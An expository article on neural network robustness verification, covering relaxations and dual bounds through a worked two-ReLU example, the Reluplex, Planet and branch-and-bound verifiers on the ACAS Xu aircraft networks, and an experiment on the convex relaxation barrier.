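# Yes-or-no certificates and optimised bounds in neural network robustness verification

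## What a robustness verifier has to establish

Neural network verification aims to prove statements about a trained network for every input in some set, whereas ordinary testing checks only a sample. Robustness is its most familiar subject. Small, carefully chosen changes to an image can change a classifier's correct answer, and someone who wants to use the classifier in a car may want a guarantee that no change below a given size will do so. A robustness verifier is a program that takes a network, an input and a limit on the size of the change, and tries to produce this guarantee.

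A verifier has to show that no harmful change to the input can exist. Failing to find one by attacking the network is not enough, because the attack may just be weak. *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* (Dvijotham, Stanforth et al., 2018) cites earlier work in which weak attacks led to wrong conclusions about robustness.

A verifier can prove that a network is robust by working out how bad the worst allowed change to the input is. This is an optimisation problem, but the proof only has to show that the worst case is harmless. It does not require the exact optimum, as Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020) state in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*. Yet α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the field's 2026 competition, computes bounds on the worst case and improves them by gradient ascent, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The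 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Explaining what improving the bounds can and cannot achieve requires a few definitions and a network small enough to work through by hand.

### The perturbation set, the violation and v*

A feed-forward network computes its output in layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's values, adds constants, and applies a simple non-linear function to each result. The only such function needed here is the ReLU, a very common choice defined as ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

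The perturbation set contains all the inputs that a proof of robustness must cover, and the proof does not apply to inputs outside it. For an image, the set is usually a box containing every image whose pixel values each differ from the original's by at most some ε. *Partition-Based Convex Relaxations for Certifying the Robustness of ReLU Neural Networks* (Anderson, Ma and colleagues, 2021) allows any bounded convex region with flat sides, and Dvijotham and colleagues also treat sets that limit how many input values may change.

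The violation is a number computed from the network's output that is above zero exactly when the property fails at that input. A classifier gives each class a score and picks the class with the highest. If the true class is i and a rival is j, the violation is the score of j minus the score of i. With ten classes there are nine rivals, and so nine violations. Dvijotham and colleagues check each one separately, but the largest of the nine can equally be used as a single violation, as in *Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification* (Kern, Kleine Büning and Sinz, 2022).

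The worst-case violation, v*, is the maximum violation over the whole perturbation set. The property holds if v* ≤ 0. If v* > 0, some allowed input breaks the property, and that input is a counterexample. Kern and colleagues also state that any number u with v* ≤ u ≤ 0 proves the property. A verifier can therefore prove the property by finding such a u, without computing v*.

### Signs and ties

Much of the literature uses the opposite sign and looks for the minimum of the margin, which is the true class's score minus the rival's. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, call a network robust at an input when the minimum margin is above zero. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021) reduces verification to finding the sign of a minimum. The problem is the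 same under either convention, but a lower bound on the margin becomes an upper bound on the violation when the sign is flipped.

If v* = 0, some allowed input brings a rival class level with the true class, but none puts a rival ahead. The network counts as robust under the rule v* ≤ 0 but fails under the rule used by Bunel and colleagues, who require the true class to score strictly higher (v* < 0). Either choice is defensible. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) describes the field's common format for stating such questions, which allows both kinds of comparison.

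An exact tie at the worst point would be a coincidence in exact arithmetic, but computers round, and rounding matters near zero. Earlier editions of the competition accepted counterexamples that met the specification within a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that loosening the constraints changes the problem, so one tool could prove the original property while another "refuted" it with a point that met only the loosened constraints, and both could count as correct. The 2026 rules require the input to meet its constraints exactly. A point whose output meets the constraints only within 0.0001 can no longer overturn another tool's proof.

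Rounding can also limit what a proof covers. Many verifiers treat the network as a function on the real numbers, but the deployed network runs in finite precision, so the proof may not hold for it. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) exploits this gap to mislead every sound verifier known to its authors. Roy and colleagues have the user declare a query as real-valued, which explicitly permits the tool to ignore rounding. The mathematics below also assumes real numbers, so its results may not hold in finite precision.

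### Sound verifiers, complete verifiers and relaxations

A verifier returns one of three verdicts: holds, violated or unknown. It is sound if it never declares a false property true, and complete if, given enough time, it settles every property. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returned "unknown" would be sound. Verification is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so nobody expects a complete method to be fast on every instance. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that the problem stays hard even with a single hidden layer and a single output.

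The difficulty comes from the ReLUs. Without them, the network would be a single linear function, which is easy to maximise over a box. A ReLU whose input keeps the same sign over the whole perturbation set adds no difficulty, because it either always outputs zero or always passes its input through. The problem is hard because of unstable ReLUs, whose inputs can be positive or negative within that set.

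A relaxation replaces the exact behaviour of these units with a looser description that is easier to handle. This description must include everything the network can do, and it usually includes other behaviour too. Because the relaxation maximises over more possibilities, its maximum is at least v*. If that maximum is at or below zero, the property holds.

### A network with two ReLUs

The example comes from Bunel and colleagues, with one change: their property is strict, and the version here allows equality. The network has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −2 and 2. Let s = x1 + x2, so that s lies between −4 and 4. The output is

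y = −ReLU(s) − ReLU(−s).

The property to prove is y ≥ −5. The violation is therefore −5 − y, or ReLU(s) + ReLU(−s) − 5.

By hand this is easy. At most one of the two ReLUs is above zero at any time, so their sum is just the absolute value of s, which is never more than 4. Hence v* = 4 − 5 = −1, which the network reaches at the inputs (2, 2) and (−2, −2). The property holds with 1 to spare. (Bunel and colleagues print −3 as a refined lower bound on y for this network. It must be a slip, since y = −4 at (2, 2).)

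A verifier cannot rely on recognising that two units add up to an absolute value. The crudest mechanical method is interval arithmetic, which computes a lower and an upper limit for each operation in turn. Both s and −s lie in [−4, 4], so each ReLU lies in [0, 4], their sum is at most 8, and the violation is at most 3. This bound is valid, but it is positive, so it does not rule out a violation.

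The loss arises because the calculation adds the two ReLUs' maximum outputs as if both could occur at once, when the first outputs 4 only at s = 4 and the second only at s = −4. Kern and colleagues call this the dependency problem. They illustrate it by subtracting an interval from itself, which gives an interval around zero when the right answer is zero. The error compounds as each layer feeds into the next.

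The triangle relaxation keeps track of s. Suppose a ReLU's input z lies between l and u, with l below zero and u above it. On that range the graph of the ReLU is flat up to zero and then rises with slope 1. Draw the straight line between its two ends. The graph never goes above that line, which gives

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

together with ReLU(z) ≥ 0 and ReLU(z) ≥ z. These three inequalities enclose a triangle, which is the smallest convex region containing the graph. They are all linear, so finding the relaxation's maximum is a linear program, a kind of problem that standard software solves well.

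In the example, l = −4 and u = 4 for both units. The upper line gives ReLU(s) ≤ s/2 + 2 for the first and ReLU(−s) ≤ −s/2 + 2 for the second. Adding the two bounds cancels s, so the sum of the ReLUs is at most 4 and the violation is at most −1, which proves the property. The relaxation gives v* exactly here, but one should not expect this for larger networks.

### Dual variables, and how much optimising the proof needs

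Both methods supply an upper limit on each ReLU: the constant 4 from the intervals and a sloping line from the triangle. Any weighted average of two valid upper limits is also valid. Put weight t on the triangle's line and 1 − t on the constant, with t between 0 and 1:

ReLU(s) ≤ ts/2 + 4 − 2t and ReLU(−s) ≤ −ts/2 + 4 − 2t.

The sum is at most 8 − 4t, and the violation is at most 3 − 4t. At t = 0 this is the interval bound, 3, and at t = 1 it is the triangle bound, −1. The bound on the violation reaches zero at t = 3/4, and every t from there upward proves the property. An optimiser would continue to t = 1 to get the best bound available, but the property is already proved at t = 3/4.

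The two units can have different weights, t1 and t2. The bound is then 3 minus four times the smaller weight, so any pair in which both weights are at least 3/4 is a certificate. These pairs fill a corner of the square of possible weights, and the optimum is a single point in that corner. A verifier that only has to give a yes-or-no answer can use any point in the corner.

The weights are a simple case of dual variables, which are multipliers attached to the constraints of an optimisation problem. Dvijotham and colleagues reach the same bounds without drawing a triangle. Detach the two ReLUs from s and give them free inputs z1 and z2, each anywhere in [−4, 4]. Then charge a price μ for disagreement with the real network, in which z1 = s and z2 = −s:

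ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2) − 5 − μ(z1 − s) − μ(z2 + s).

When the free inputs equal the real ones, both multiplier terms are zero and the expression equals the violation. Its maximum over all z1, z2 and s is therefore at least v*. This property, called weak duality, holds for every permitted choice of the multipliers μ, so even a bad choice gives a valid upper bound on v*.

The maximum is also easy to compute, because the terms in s cancel and each z can be maximised separately. For μ between 0 and 1, the largest value of ReLU(z) − μz is either 4 − 4μ, at z = 4, or 4μ, at z = −4. The bound is twice the greater of these, minus 5. It is 3 at μ = 0 and −1 at μ = 1/2. Any μ from 3/8 to 5/8 gives a certificate. Substituting μ = t/2 gives 3 − 4t again, so this method produces the same family of bounds.

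A real network has as many multipliers as constraints, often many thousands, and the verifier improves them step by step. Each step gives a valid bound, so Dvijotham and colleagues describe their method as one that can stop at any time. *Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification* (2022), which works with margins, also observes that each evaluation of the dual function gives a valid bound and that a bound is often all that verification needs.

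### When the bound stays above zero

A bound above zero does not show whether a property is true or false. The interval bound of 3 came from a true property. Changing the property to y ≥ −3, which is false because y = −4 at (2, 2), raises the interval bound to 5.

More work on the multipliers can sometimes lower the bound, but each relaxation has a lowest achievable bound, which can be above zero even when the property is true. Suppose two identical ReLUs receive the same input s, and one output is subtracted from the other. The result is always zero, so the property that it never exceeds 1 holds with v* = −1. The triangle relaxation treats the two ReLUs as separate units. At s = 0, the first can then be as high as 2 and the second as low as 0, so the relaxation's maximum violation is 2 − 1 = 1. Bunel and colleagues built a family of test networks on this pattern, with two identical streams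 that cancel and leave a known constant.

No choice of dual variables for that relaxation can give a bound below 1, because by weak duality every dual bound is at least the relaxation's maximum. Salman and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the best dual variables reach that maximum exactly. They also show that the scheme of Dvijotham and colleagues reaches the same value as the triangle relaxation, even though it keeps the original ReLUs.

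If the triangle relaxation is too loose, the verifier can use a tighter one, or the network can be retrained. The triangle is the best convex description of a ReLU as a function of its single input z, but z is a weighted sum of many values, and a tighter relaxation can describe the unit as a function of all of them. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) shows that the gain at a single unit can grow in proportion to the number of those values. Retraining may not remove all the looseness, because some of it comes from the function the network computes. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) proves that the triangle relaxation is not exact for any finite ReLU network that computes the larger of two inputs.

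The other remedy is to split the problem into cases. In the network with two copies, both units pass s through when s ≥ 0, and both output zero when s ≤ 0. The violation is −1 in each case. Branch and bound repeats this splitting wherever a bound is still too weak, and discards each part once its bound settles it. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) describes this method as the basis of many leading verifiers. Anderson and colleagues prove that for one hidden layer, a full split by the sign of every unit's input eliminates the relaxation's error. This requires solving up to 2ⁿ linear programs for n units.

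### Asking for a point or asking for the maximum

Once the relaxation is fixed, a verifier can either compute the maximum violation, r, over the relaxation or check whether the relaxation contains any point with a violation above zero. The second is a feasibility problem.

For a linear relaxation over a bounded region, yes-or-no certificates and optimised bounds settle the same properties. The region contains a point with a violation above zero exactly when the largest violation, r, is positive. If there is no such point, then r ≤ 0 and the property holds. In the example, the question is whether the two ReLUs can add up to more than 5. The inequalities with t = 3/4 show that the sum is at most 5, so the answer is no, and showing this doesn't require finding the true maximum, which is 4. Farkas' lemma, a classical theorem on linear inequalities, guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever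 the answer is no.

The equivalence can fail when the bound is exactly zero, so the test has to match the property's inequality, strict or non-strict. Linear programming software works with non-strict inequalities, so in practice it searches for a point with a violation of zero or more. For the property y ≥ −4, v* and r are both exactly 0. The bound r = 0 proves the property, but the non-strict search finds the point (2, 2) and leaves the property unproved. For the strict property y > −4, the same point is a real counterexample, and the search is correct to return it.

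Bunel and colleagues encountered a practical version of this. They used a mixed-integer solver, which handles ReLUs exactly through binary variables, only to find an input whose output was at or below zero, which counted as a violation. The solver stoped as soon as it found a solution with value zero, but because of large constants in the encoding, some of these solutions were not valid counterexamples. When it instead minimised the output and stopped at the first negative value, it solved every problem in the same collection. This favours optimising, but the advantage concerns numerical errors near zero and doesn't change the logic.

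So for a fixed linear relaxation, a feasibility search and a maximisation can prove the same properties, but they differ in how much computation they need. The search can stop as soon as it finds adequate multipliers or a violating point, while the maximisation has to close in on r. In return, the maximisation gives a bound that has other uses. For example, the bound at t = 1 shows that y ≥ −4, which also proves y ≥ −4.5. The certificate at t = 3/4 shows only that y ≥ −5, and proving the stricter property would need t of at least 7/8.

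### Evidence for each verdict

A single input is enough to prove the verdict "violated". To refute y ≥ −3, for example, a verifier can supply the input (2, 2). Anyone can run the network on it, get −4 and see that the property fails, without trusting or understanding the verifier. For this reason, when two competing tools disagree, Ladner and colleagues place the burden of proof on the one that reports a violation.

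"Holds" is a statement about infinitely many inputs, but the evidence for it can be short. For y ≥ −5, it is one number, t, and a line of arithmetic. But when a verifier has had to split, each part needs its own multipliers, and the proof becomes a tree that mirrors the search, as *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes. The number of splits, and with it the size of the proof, can be exponential in the number of neurons, according to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025). A better way of writing proofs may not always prevent this. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) explains that a method that gave every true property a proof of polynomial size would show that NP = coNP, which is a major open problem and may well be false.

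## Aircraft collision avoidance networks: satisfiability search against branch and bound

Reluplex and Planet, two verifiers from 2017, search for a counterexample and report whether one exists, without computing v*. Bunel and colleagues later showed that both are special cases of branch and bound, and built their own branch-and-bound verifiers, which settled far more properties of the same aircraft networks. Most of the evidence suggests that this improvement came from other differences between the tools, not from replacing search with optimisation.

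### The networks and their properties

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers first used a lookup table that maps sensor readings to advice, but the table takes up more than 2 GB, which is a concern for certified aircraft hardware. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied a prototype that replaces the table with 45 neural networks, which together need less than 3 MB.

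Each network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its heading and the two aircraft's speeds. It has six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs each. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to either side, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score. It picks one of the 45 networks according to the previous advice, which has five possible values, and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, which has nine.

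Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. Most are not robustness properties in the narrow sense, because they cover a whole type of encounter rather than the neighbourhood of one input. One property concerns a distant intruder that is much slower than the drone, and requires the clear-of-conflict score to stay at or below 1,500, so the violation is that score minus 1,500. Another requires that the network never advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Some properties apply to nearly all the networks and some to only one. Katz and colleagues report their main results on 171 network-property pairs, while Bunel and colleagues count 188 properties in the collection they took from Katz and colleagues.

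### How Reluplex searches

Reluplex is a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetical constraints has a solution. It extends simplex, a standard method for solving linear programs. Simplex usually has two phases. The first finds a point that meets all the constraints, and the second moves from there to the best such point. Katz and colleagues leave out the second phase because they only need to know whether a solution exists.

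The constraints describe a counterexample. They contain the limits on the inputs, the network's weighted sums and the negation of the property. Each ReLU gets two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and their values may temporarily violate the ReLU function. Reluplex gives every variable a value and then adjusts the values to remove violations.

1. If a variable lies outside its limits, Reluplex uses simplex steps to bring it back while keeping all the equations true. If no other variable in its equation has room to move, the constraints contradict each other and this branch contains no counterexample.
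2. Once all the limits hold, Reluplex looks for a ReLU whose output is not max(0, input) and changes one of the two values to match the other. This may push some variable outside its limits, which sends the procedure back to step 1.
3. If every ReLU is correct as well, the current values are a counterexample.
4. If Reluplex has repaired the same ReLU five times, it splits the problem in two. In one branch the ReLU's input is at most zero and its output is zero, and in the other the input is at least zero and passes through.

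The repairs could go on forever without the last step. Katz and colleagues found by experiment that five was a good threshold.

Bunel and colleagues trace Reluplex's first repairs on the two-ReLU network from the previous section, where y = −ReLU(s) − ReLU(−s) and Reluplex searches for an input that gives y ≤ −5. All values start at zero. Simplex sets the two ReLU outputs to 1 and 4, giving y = −5. The second ReLU now outputs 4 on an input of 0, so Reluplex raises its input to 4. This forces s = −4, and x1 and x2 both become −2. The first ReLU then outputs 1 on an input of −4. Correcting that output to 0 would give y = −4, which violates y ≤ −5 again.

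No counterexample exists, but Reluplex has to split to prove this. Its only upper limit on the output of an unstable ReLU is the constant u, here 4, which doesn't rule out a total of 5. Splitting on the sign of s does, since in each half one ReLU outputs zero and the other at most 4.

Reluplex has two ways to avoid splits. It uses the equations to narrow the limits on each variable, and a ReLU whose input can no longer change sign needs no split. On the aircraft networks, splitting about 10% of the ReLUs often fixed the input signs of all the others. It also uses conflict analysis, a standard technique in such solvers, which traces a contradiction back to the splits that caused it. If Reluplex has made eight nested splits and finds a contradiction that follows from the first five, it can undo the last three at once, without trying their other branches.

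Reluplex settled 166 of the 171 pairs, finding that 130 hold and 36 are violated. One counterexample confirmed a disagreement with the lookup table that had already appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain that network. The other 35 violations were all of a single property, and Katz and colleagues judged the behaviour acceptable. The proofs were slow. The property about the score of 1,500 took an average of 2.7 hours per network on the 41 networks where Reluplex finished, and one property of a single network took 50 hours. The team also tested ordinary robustness around five inputs. For one input, the proof took 6 seconds when each input value could change by 0.01 and about four hours when it could change by 0.1.

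These verdicts come from floating-point arithmetic. Reluplex tracks accumulated rounding error and recomputes its equations when the error grows too large, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee soundness. Bunel and colleagues later ran Reluplex on their networks with two cancelling streams, where every property is true, but it reported several as violated.

### Planet, and the optimisation inside a yes-or-no search

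*Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) introduced Planet, which works directly on the ReLUs' phases. A SAT solver, which handles true-or-false variables, chooses whether each ReLU outputs zero or passes its input through. Before each new choice, a linear programming solver checks whether the choices so far allow a counterexample, using the triangle relaxation for the undecided ReLUs. If the linear program has no solution, Planet can discard every way of completing those choices. Once every phase is chosen, the linear program describes the network exactly, so any solution is a counterexample.

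After a failed check, Planet records a conflict clause, a rule that forbids the offending combination of phases. Shorter clauses, which name fewer ReLUs, rule out more of the search. To find a short one, Planet lets the constraints of each chosen phase be violated for a penalty and minimises the total penalty. It then enforces the most violated constraint and repeats until the enforced constraints alone are contradictory. The clause names only the ReLUs those constraints belong to.

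So Planet solves optimisation problems even though its answer is yes or no. It also does this before the search, when it minimises and maximises the value of every unit over the relaxation. The results narrow the limits l and u on each ReLU's input, which makes the triangles smaller. These optimised bounds are on the network's internal values, not on the violation. They can save a lot of searching. On the two-ReLU network, Planet proves the property before the search begins.

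Ehlers tested these linear constraints on a small network that predicts whether two vehicles on curved paths will collide. This network and its 500 verification problems became the CollisionDetection benchmark. The SMT solver Yices and the commercial optimiser Gurobi were too slow to be practical without Planet's linear constraints. Adding them made both much faster, and Gurobi then slightly outpaced Planet on most problems, so the constraints affected speed more here than the choice of search program did.

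### Branch and bound, with and without the maximum

Bunel and colleagues start from an algorithm that computes v* to within a small tolerance. They minimise a margin, but the steps are the same for maximising the violation. The algorithm keeps a list of parts of the problem and the largest violation found so far at any actual input. This value starts at minus infinity.

At each step, the branch-and-bound algorithm takes a part from the list and splits it. For each new part, it runs the network on one or more inputs, which may reveal a larger violation than any found so far. It also solves a relaxation to get an upper bound on the violation in that part. The algorithm discards any part whose upper bound is no higher than the largest violation found, because that part cannot contain a larger one. It stops when the highest upper bound left on the list is within the tolerance of the largest violation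 found.

A few changes turn this into a yes-or-no procedure. The algorithm sets the largest violation found to zero at the start, although no input has reached it, and so discards every part whose bound is at or below zero. Only the sign of the bound now matters, so a feasibility test on each part can replace the maximisation. The algorithm stops as soon as it finds a real input with a violation above zero.

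The false property y ≥ −3 for the two-ReLU network shows what this saves. The violation is |s| − 3, which is 0.5 at the input (2, 1.5). That is enough for the verdict "violated", but an optimiser would have to continue until it reached v* = 1 at (2, 2) or (−2, −2). The yes-or-no version also saves work on true properties. It can discard a part with a bound of −0.1 immediately, while the optimiser may have to keep splitting that part because it could contain the maximum.

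Reluplex and Planet both fit this yes-or-no form. They split on the phases of ReLUs and discard a case when its relaxation has no solution. Reluplex also searches for a counterexample as it repairs violated ReLU constraints, but Planet can report one only after choosing a phase for every ReLU.

A general-purpose mixed-integer solver can also do the branching. For a ReLU with input z between l and u and output x, the encoding adds a variable d that must be 0 or 1:

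x ≥ 0, x ≥ z, x ≤ ud and x ≤ z − l(1 − d).

If d = 0, these constraints force x = 0 and z ≤ 0. If d = 1, they force x = z and z ≥ 0. The solver's relaxation allows d to be a fraction. The two upper limits on x then meet at d = (z − l)/(u − l), where both equal u(z − l)/(u − l), the upper line of the triangle. The encoding therefore relaxes to the same triangle that Planet uses, and narrower limits l and u tighten it in the same way. When Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with Gurobi, they used one very large constant in place of l and u, which makes the relaxation much looser. Gurobi solved three of their eight simple test properties, and Reluplex solved all eight.

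### The results on the two benchmarks

Bunel and colleagues gave each tool two hours per property on one processor core and rejected any counterexample that failed when they checked it. Their best method, BaBSB, splits the range of one of the five inputs, chosen by estimating how much each possible split would improve the bound. These estimates are loose but very quick to compute. They come from a feasible but unoptimised choice of dual variables, as Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017) explain in an earlier version of the work, *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*. After the split, BaBSB uses linear programming to recompute the limits on every unit and to bound the output.

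On the aircraft networks, Reluplex solved 149 of the 188 properties (79.26%) in two hours. BaBSB solved 185 (98.40%) within one hour, and reached Reluplex's final share in about a hundredth of the time. Reluplex's figure depends on the two-hour limit. In the original experiments, it solved five of the six properties that concern a single network, but took more than five hours on each of the five.

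The CollisionDetection network is much shallower, and the tools ranked differently on it. Most solved every problem within about ten seconds, and Planet, Reluplex and the mixed-integer solver were extremely fast. One of the new branch-and-bound methods, reluBaB, was much slower than the rest because the problems were too easy for its careful bounding to save as much time as it took.

### What separated the tools

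The table shows how the tools worked on these two benchmarks. The last column gives the average time each tool spent on one part of the search, measured on 20 of the aircraft properties.

| Tool | Linear programming solver | How it splits | Limits on each unit | Seconds per part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | GLPK | on ReLUs it has often repaired | tightened as the search proceeds | 0.30 |
| Planet | GLPK | on ReLUs, in no special order | one linear approximation, built at the start | 0.0015 |
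| MIPplanet (mixed-integer) | Gurobi | left to Gurobi | taken from Planet's relaxation at the start | 0.017 |
| reluBaB | Gurobi | on the first unstable ReLU | recomputed for every part | 1.69 |
| BaB | Gurobi | on the input with the widest range | recomputed for every part | 2.11 |
| BaBSB | Gurobi | on the input with the best estimated gain | recomputed for every part | 1.81 |

BaBSB and Reluplex differ in every column, so the gap between them cannot be attributed to any single feature. Bunel and colleagues note that GLPK, a free solver, may be slower than Gurobi.

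BaB and BaBSB differ only in how they choose which input to split, and the better choice cut the number of parts about tenfold. BaB and reluBaB performed similarly on the aircraft networks, so splitting on inputs instead of ReLUs made little difference by itself.

To measure the effect of recomputing the limits, the authors compare reluBaB with Planet, which also uses the triangle relaxation and splits on ReLUs. On the aircraft networks, reluBaB did much better, which the authors attribute to the recomputed limits. A separate measurement supports this explanation. As they shrank the input region, the bound improved much more when they rebuilt the whole relaxation than when they updated only the input ranges, especially on the deeper aircraft network.

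Two differences between reluBaB and Planet complicate the comparison. They used different linear programming solvers, and reluBaB also tries random inputs in each part, which can reveal a counterexample early. Planet does not sample, and it solved none of the false aircraft properties, so some of reluBaB's lead may come from sampling. A comparison on only the true properties, with the same solver for both tools, would be more convincing.

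Recomputing every limit is not always worthwhile either. On a larger image network with 1,226 ReLUs, reluBaB, Planet and Reluplex solved none of the easier properties in 100 seconds. BaBSR, the best method on most of that network's properties, used loose limits on the units that were quick to compute and focused on choosing which ReLU to split. It still solved a linear program to bound the output of each part.

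### Feasibility against minimisation

Unlike these comparisons, the experiment from the paper's appendix mentioned in the previous section tests whether it is better to ask for a verdict or for an optimum. Gurobi ran the same mixed-integer encoding once as a feasibility search and once as a minimisation. But the minimisation stopped at the first negative value, so it did not compute the exact minimum when the property was false.

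The invalid counterexamples that minimising avoided were on CollisionDetection. But minimising may not reliably prevent them. BlackBox, a cruder encoding that also minimised, solved every CollisionDetection problem according to the appendix, but produced several incorrect counterexamples according to the main text.

On the aircraft networks, the authors report no difference between the two forms. With either form, they found Gurobi much slower when the limits l and u on the internal units came from interval arithmetic than when they came from Planet's relaxation. So the one direct test gives minimising an advantage in numerical reliability on one benchmark and no reported advantage in speed on the other.

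Bunel and colleagues still see a use for the exact minimum, since it measures the margin by which a property holds. For the aircraft property with the threshold of 1,500, a verdict shows only that the score never exceeds it. A designer might well want to know whether the worst case is 1,499 or 200, which the optimum would show.

The margin also affects how hard the yes-or-no question is. Bunel and colleagues varied it on small networks trained to tell odd digits from even ones, and found that properties were easy to check when they held or failed by a wide margin and much harder when the margin was small. They used only 27 networks, but Ehlers saw something similar with Planet. He asked for an image that a digit classifier would score as a 2 by at least a given lead over every other digit. Planet found one with a lead of 20 in about four minutes and one with a lead of 30 in about 33 minutes.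 It proved in less than five minutes that a lead of 50 was impossible, but had no answer for 35 after four hours. The largest possible lead is therefore between 30 and 50, a range that includes the threshold Planet could not settle.

### The benchmarks in 2026

The aircraft networks are still in use. Ladner and colleagues list them in the regular track of the 2026 verification competition, which includes only benchmarks that at least half the participants vote for. The set has 45 networks and 186 problems, and the time limits total six hours, or just under two minutes per problem on average. Bunel and colleagues allowed two hours per problem, but on a single processor core, while most 2026 entrants used a graphics processor. CollisionDetection is not among the competition's 30 benchmarks.

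The entrants include descendants of both approaches. NeuralSAT, which finished fourth overall, combines the clause learning of SAT solvers with bounds on the network's values. PyRAT, which came third, splits the inputs on small problems, much as BaBSB does. The winner, α,β-CROWN, also uses branch and bound. Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, can also output proofs, and *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) uses the original algorithm in a framework for convolutional networks.

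Checking the aircraft properties has also become a standard exercise. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks* takes users of the 2026 release of MATLAB through all of the competition's properties for these networks. The competition has also added two new sets of 50 ACAS Xu problems each to its extended track. Both require version 2.0 of the VNN-LIB format, which can express properties involving more than one network.

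## Solving linear relaxations to optimality: a 22-CPU-year experiment

The branch-and-bound verifiers in the previous section solve at least one linear program for every part of the search. Many faster verifiers instead compute a valid but weaker bound in a single sweep through the network, and they fail whenever that bound stays above zero. Some of these failures are avoidable, because better dual variables would have proved the property. In 2019 Salman and colleagues measured how many were avoidable by solving the relaxations exactly on a cluster of 1,000 machines. The exact solutions proved more images robust, but for most networks they closed little of the gap between the results of fast verifiers and those of attacks.

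### Setting the dual variables by a rule

Bound propagation, the fast method, encloses each unstable ReLU between two straight lines. The upper line is the top edge of the triangle, and the lower line is αz, where z is the unit's input and the slope α lies between 0 and 1. The verifier starts from the violation at the output and works backwards. At each ReLU it substitutes the upper line if the violation rises with the ReLU's output, and the lower line if it falls. The result is one linear function of the input, which is easy to maximise over a box.

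Take the first section's network that subtracts one ReLU's output from that of an identical one, with their shared input s between −4 and 4. Suppose the property is that the difference never exceeds 3. The first ReLU is at most s/2 + 2 and the second is at least αs, so the violation is at most

s/2 + 2 − αs − 3.

The largest value of this expression for s between −4 and 4 is 4|1/2 − α| − 1. Any slope from 1/4 to 3/4 therefore proves the property, and α = 1/2 gives −1, the optimum of the triangle relaxation.

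Verifiers of this kind differ mainly in how they choose α. Fast-Lin, DeepZ and a 2018 method by Eric Wong and Zico Kolter give the lower line the same slope as the upper one, here 1/2. CROWN and DeepPoly use a slope of 0 or 1, whichever fits the ReLU more closely. In this example, either slope gives a bound of 1, which proves nothing. But on real ReLU networks, CROWN is usually the tighter method, according to *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition*.

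Salman and colleagues show that all these procedures evaluate the dual problem at a single point. Once the slopes are set, one backward pass through the weights fixes every multiplier. Any permitted dual point gives a valid bound, but this bound may be far from the best one because the procedures don't adjust the multipliers afterwards.

### What the exact solutions added

The 2019 framework covers every method that relaxes each layer of activations separately. For ReLUs the triangle is the best relaxation of this kind, so no method in the framework can beat its optimum. Salman and colleagues call this limit the convex relaxation barrier. They compared three verifiers:

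- "Rule only" uses Wong and Kolter's rule throughout.
- "Last program" uses the rule to find the limits l and u on each hidden unit's input, then solves the linear program for the output exactly.
- "All programs" also solves a linear program exactly for each limit on each hidden unit.

The last of these takes a lot of computation. By the authors' estimate, a network with 10,000 neurons needs roughly 10,000 linear programs per image. At ten seconds each, ten images would take one machine about 11 days. The whole study involved around 100 million linear programs and used more than 22 CPU-years.

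The first test used small classifiers of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Network A has one hidden layer of 500 units, and network B has two of 100. "Adversarial" training uses images altered by a strong attack, and "certified" training minimises a bound computed by Wong and Kolter's method. The table gives the robust error, which is the percentage of test images that the network misclassifies or could misclassify after a change of at most ε per pixel, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. An attack gives a lower bound on this error, and a verifier gives an upper bound. The exact solver, which uses mixed-integer programming, had an hour per image, and the table shows a range where it ran out of time on some images.

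| Network and training | ε | Attack (at least) | Exact solver | All programs (at most) | Rule only (at most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, adversarial | 0.03 | 4.17 | 4.18–5.78 | 10.04 | 13.40 |
| B, adversarial | 0.05 | 6.06 | 6.11–11.38 | 23.29 | 33.09 |
| B, adversarial | 0.1 | 15.86 | 16.25–34.37 | 61.59 | 71.34 |
| A, adversarial | 0.1 | 11.51 | 14.36–30.81 | 60.14 | 67.50 |
| B, ordinary | 0.02 | 10.06 | 10.16–13.48 | 26.41 | 35.11 |
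| B, ordinary | 0.03 | 20.37 | 20.43–48.67 | 65.70 | 75.85 |
| B, ordinary | 0.05 | 53.37 | 53.37–94.04 | 97.95 | 99.39 |
| B, certified | 0.1 | 13.39 | 14.45 | 17.24 | 18.32 |
| B, certified | 0.2 | 33.85 | 36.33 | 37.50 | 41.67 |
| B, certified | 0.3 | 57.29 | 59.85 | 60.17 | 66.85 |
| B, certified | 0.4 | 81.85 | 83.17 | 83.62 | 87.89 |

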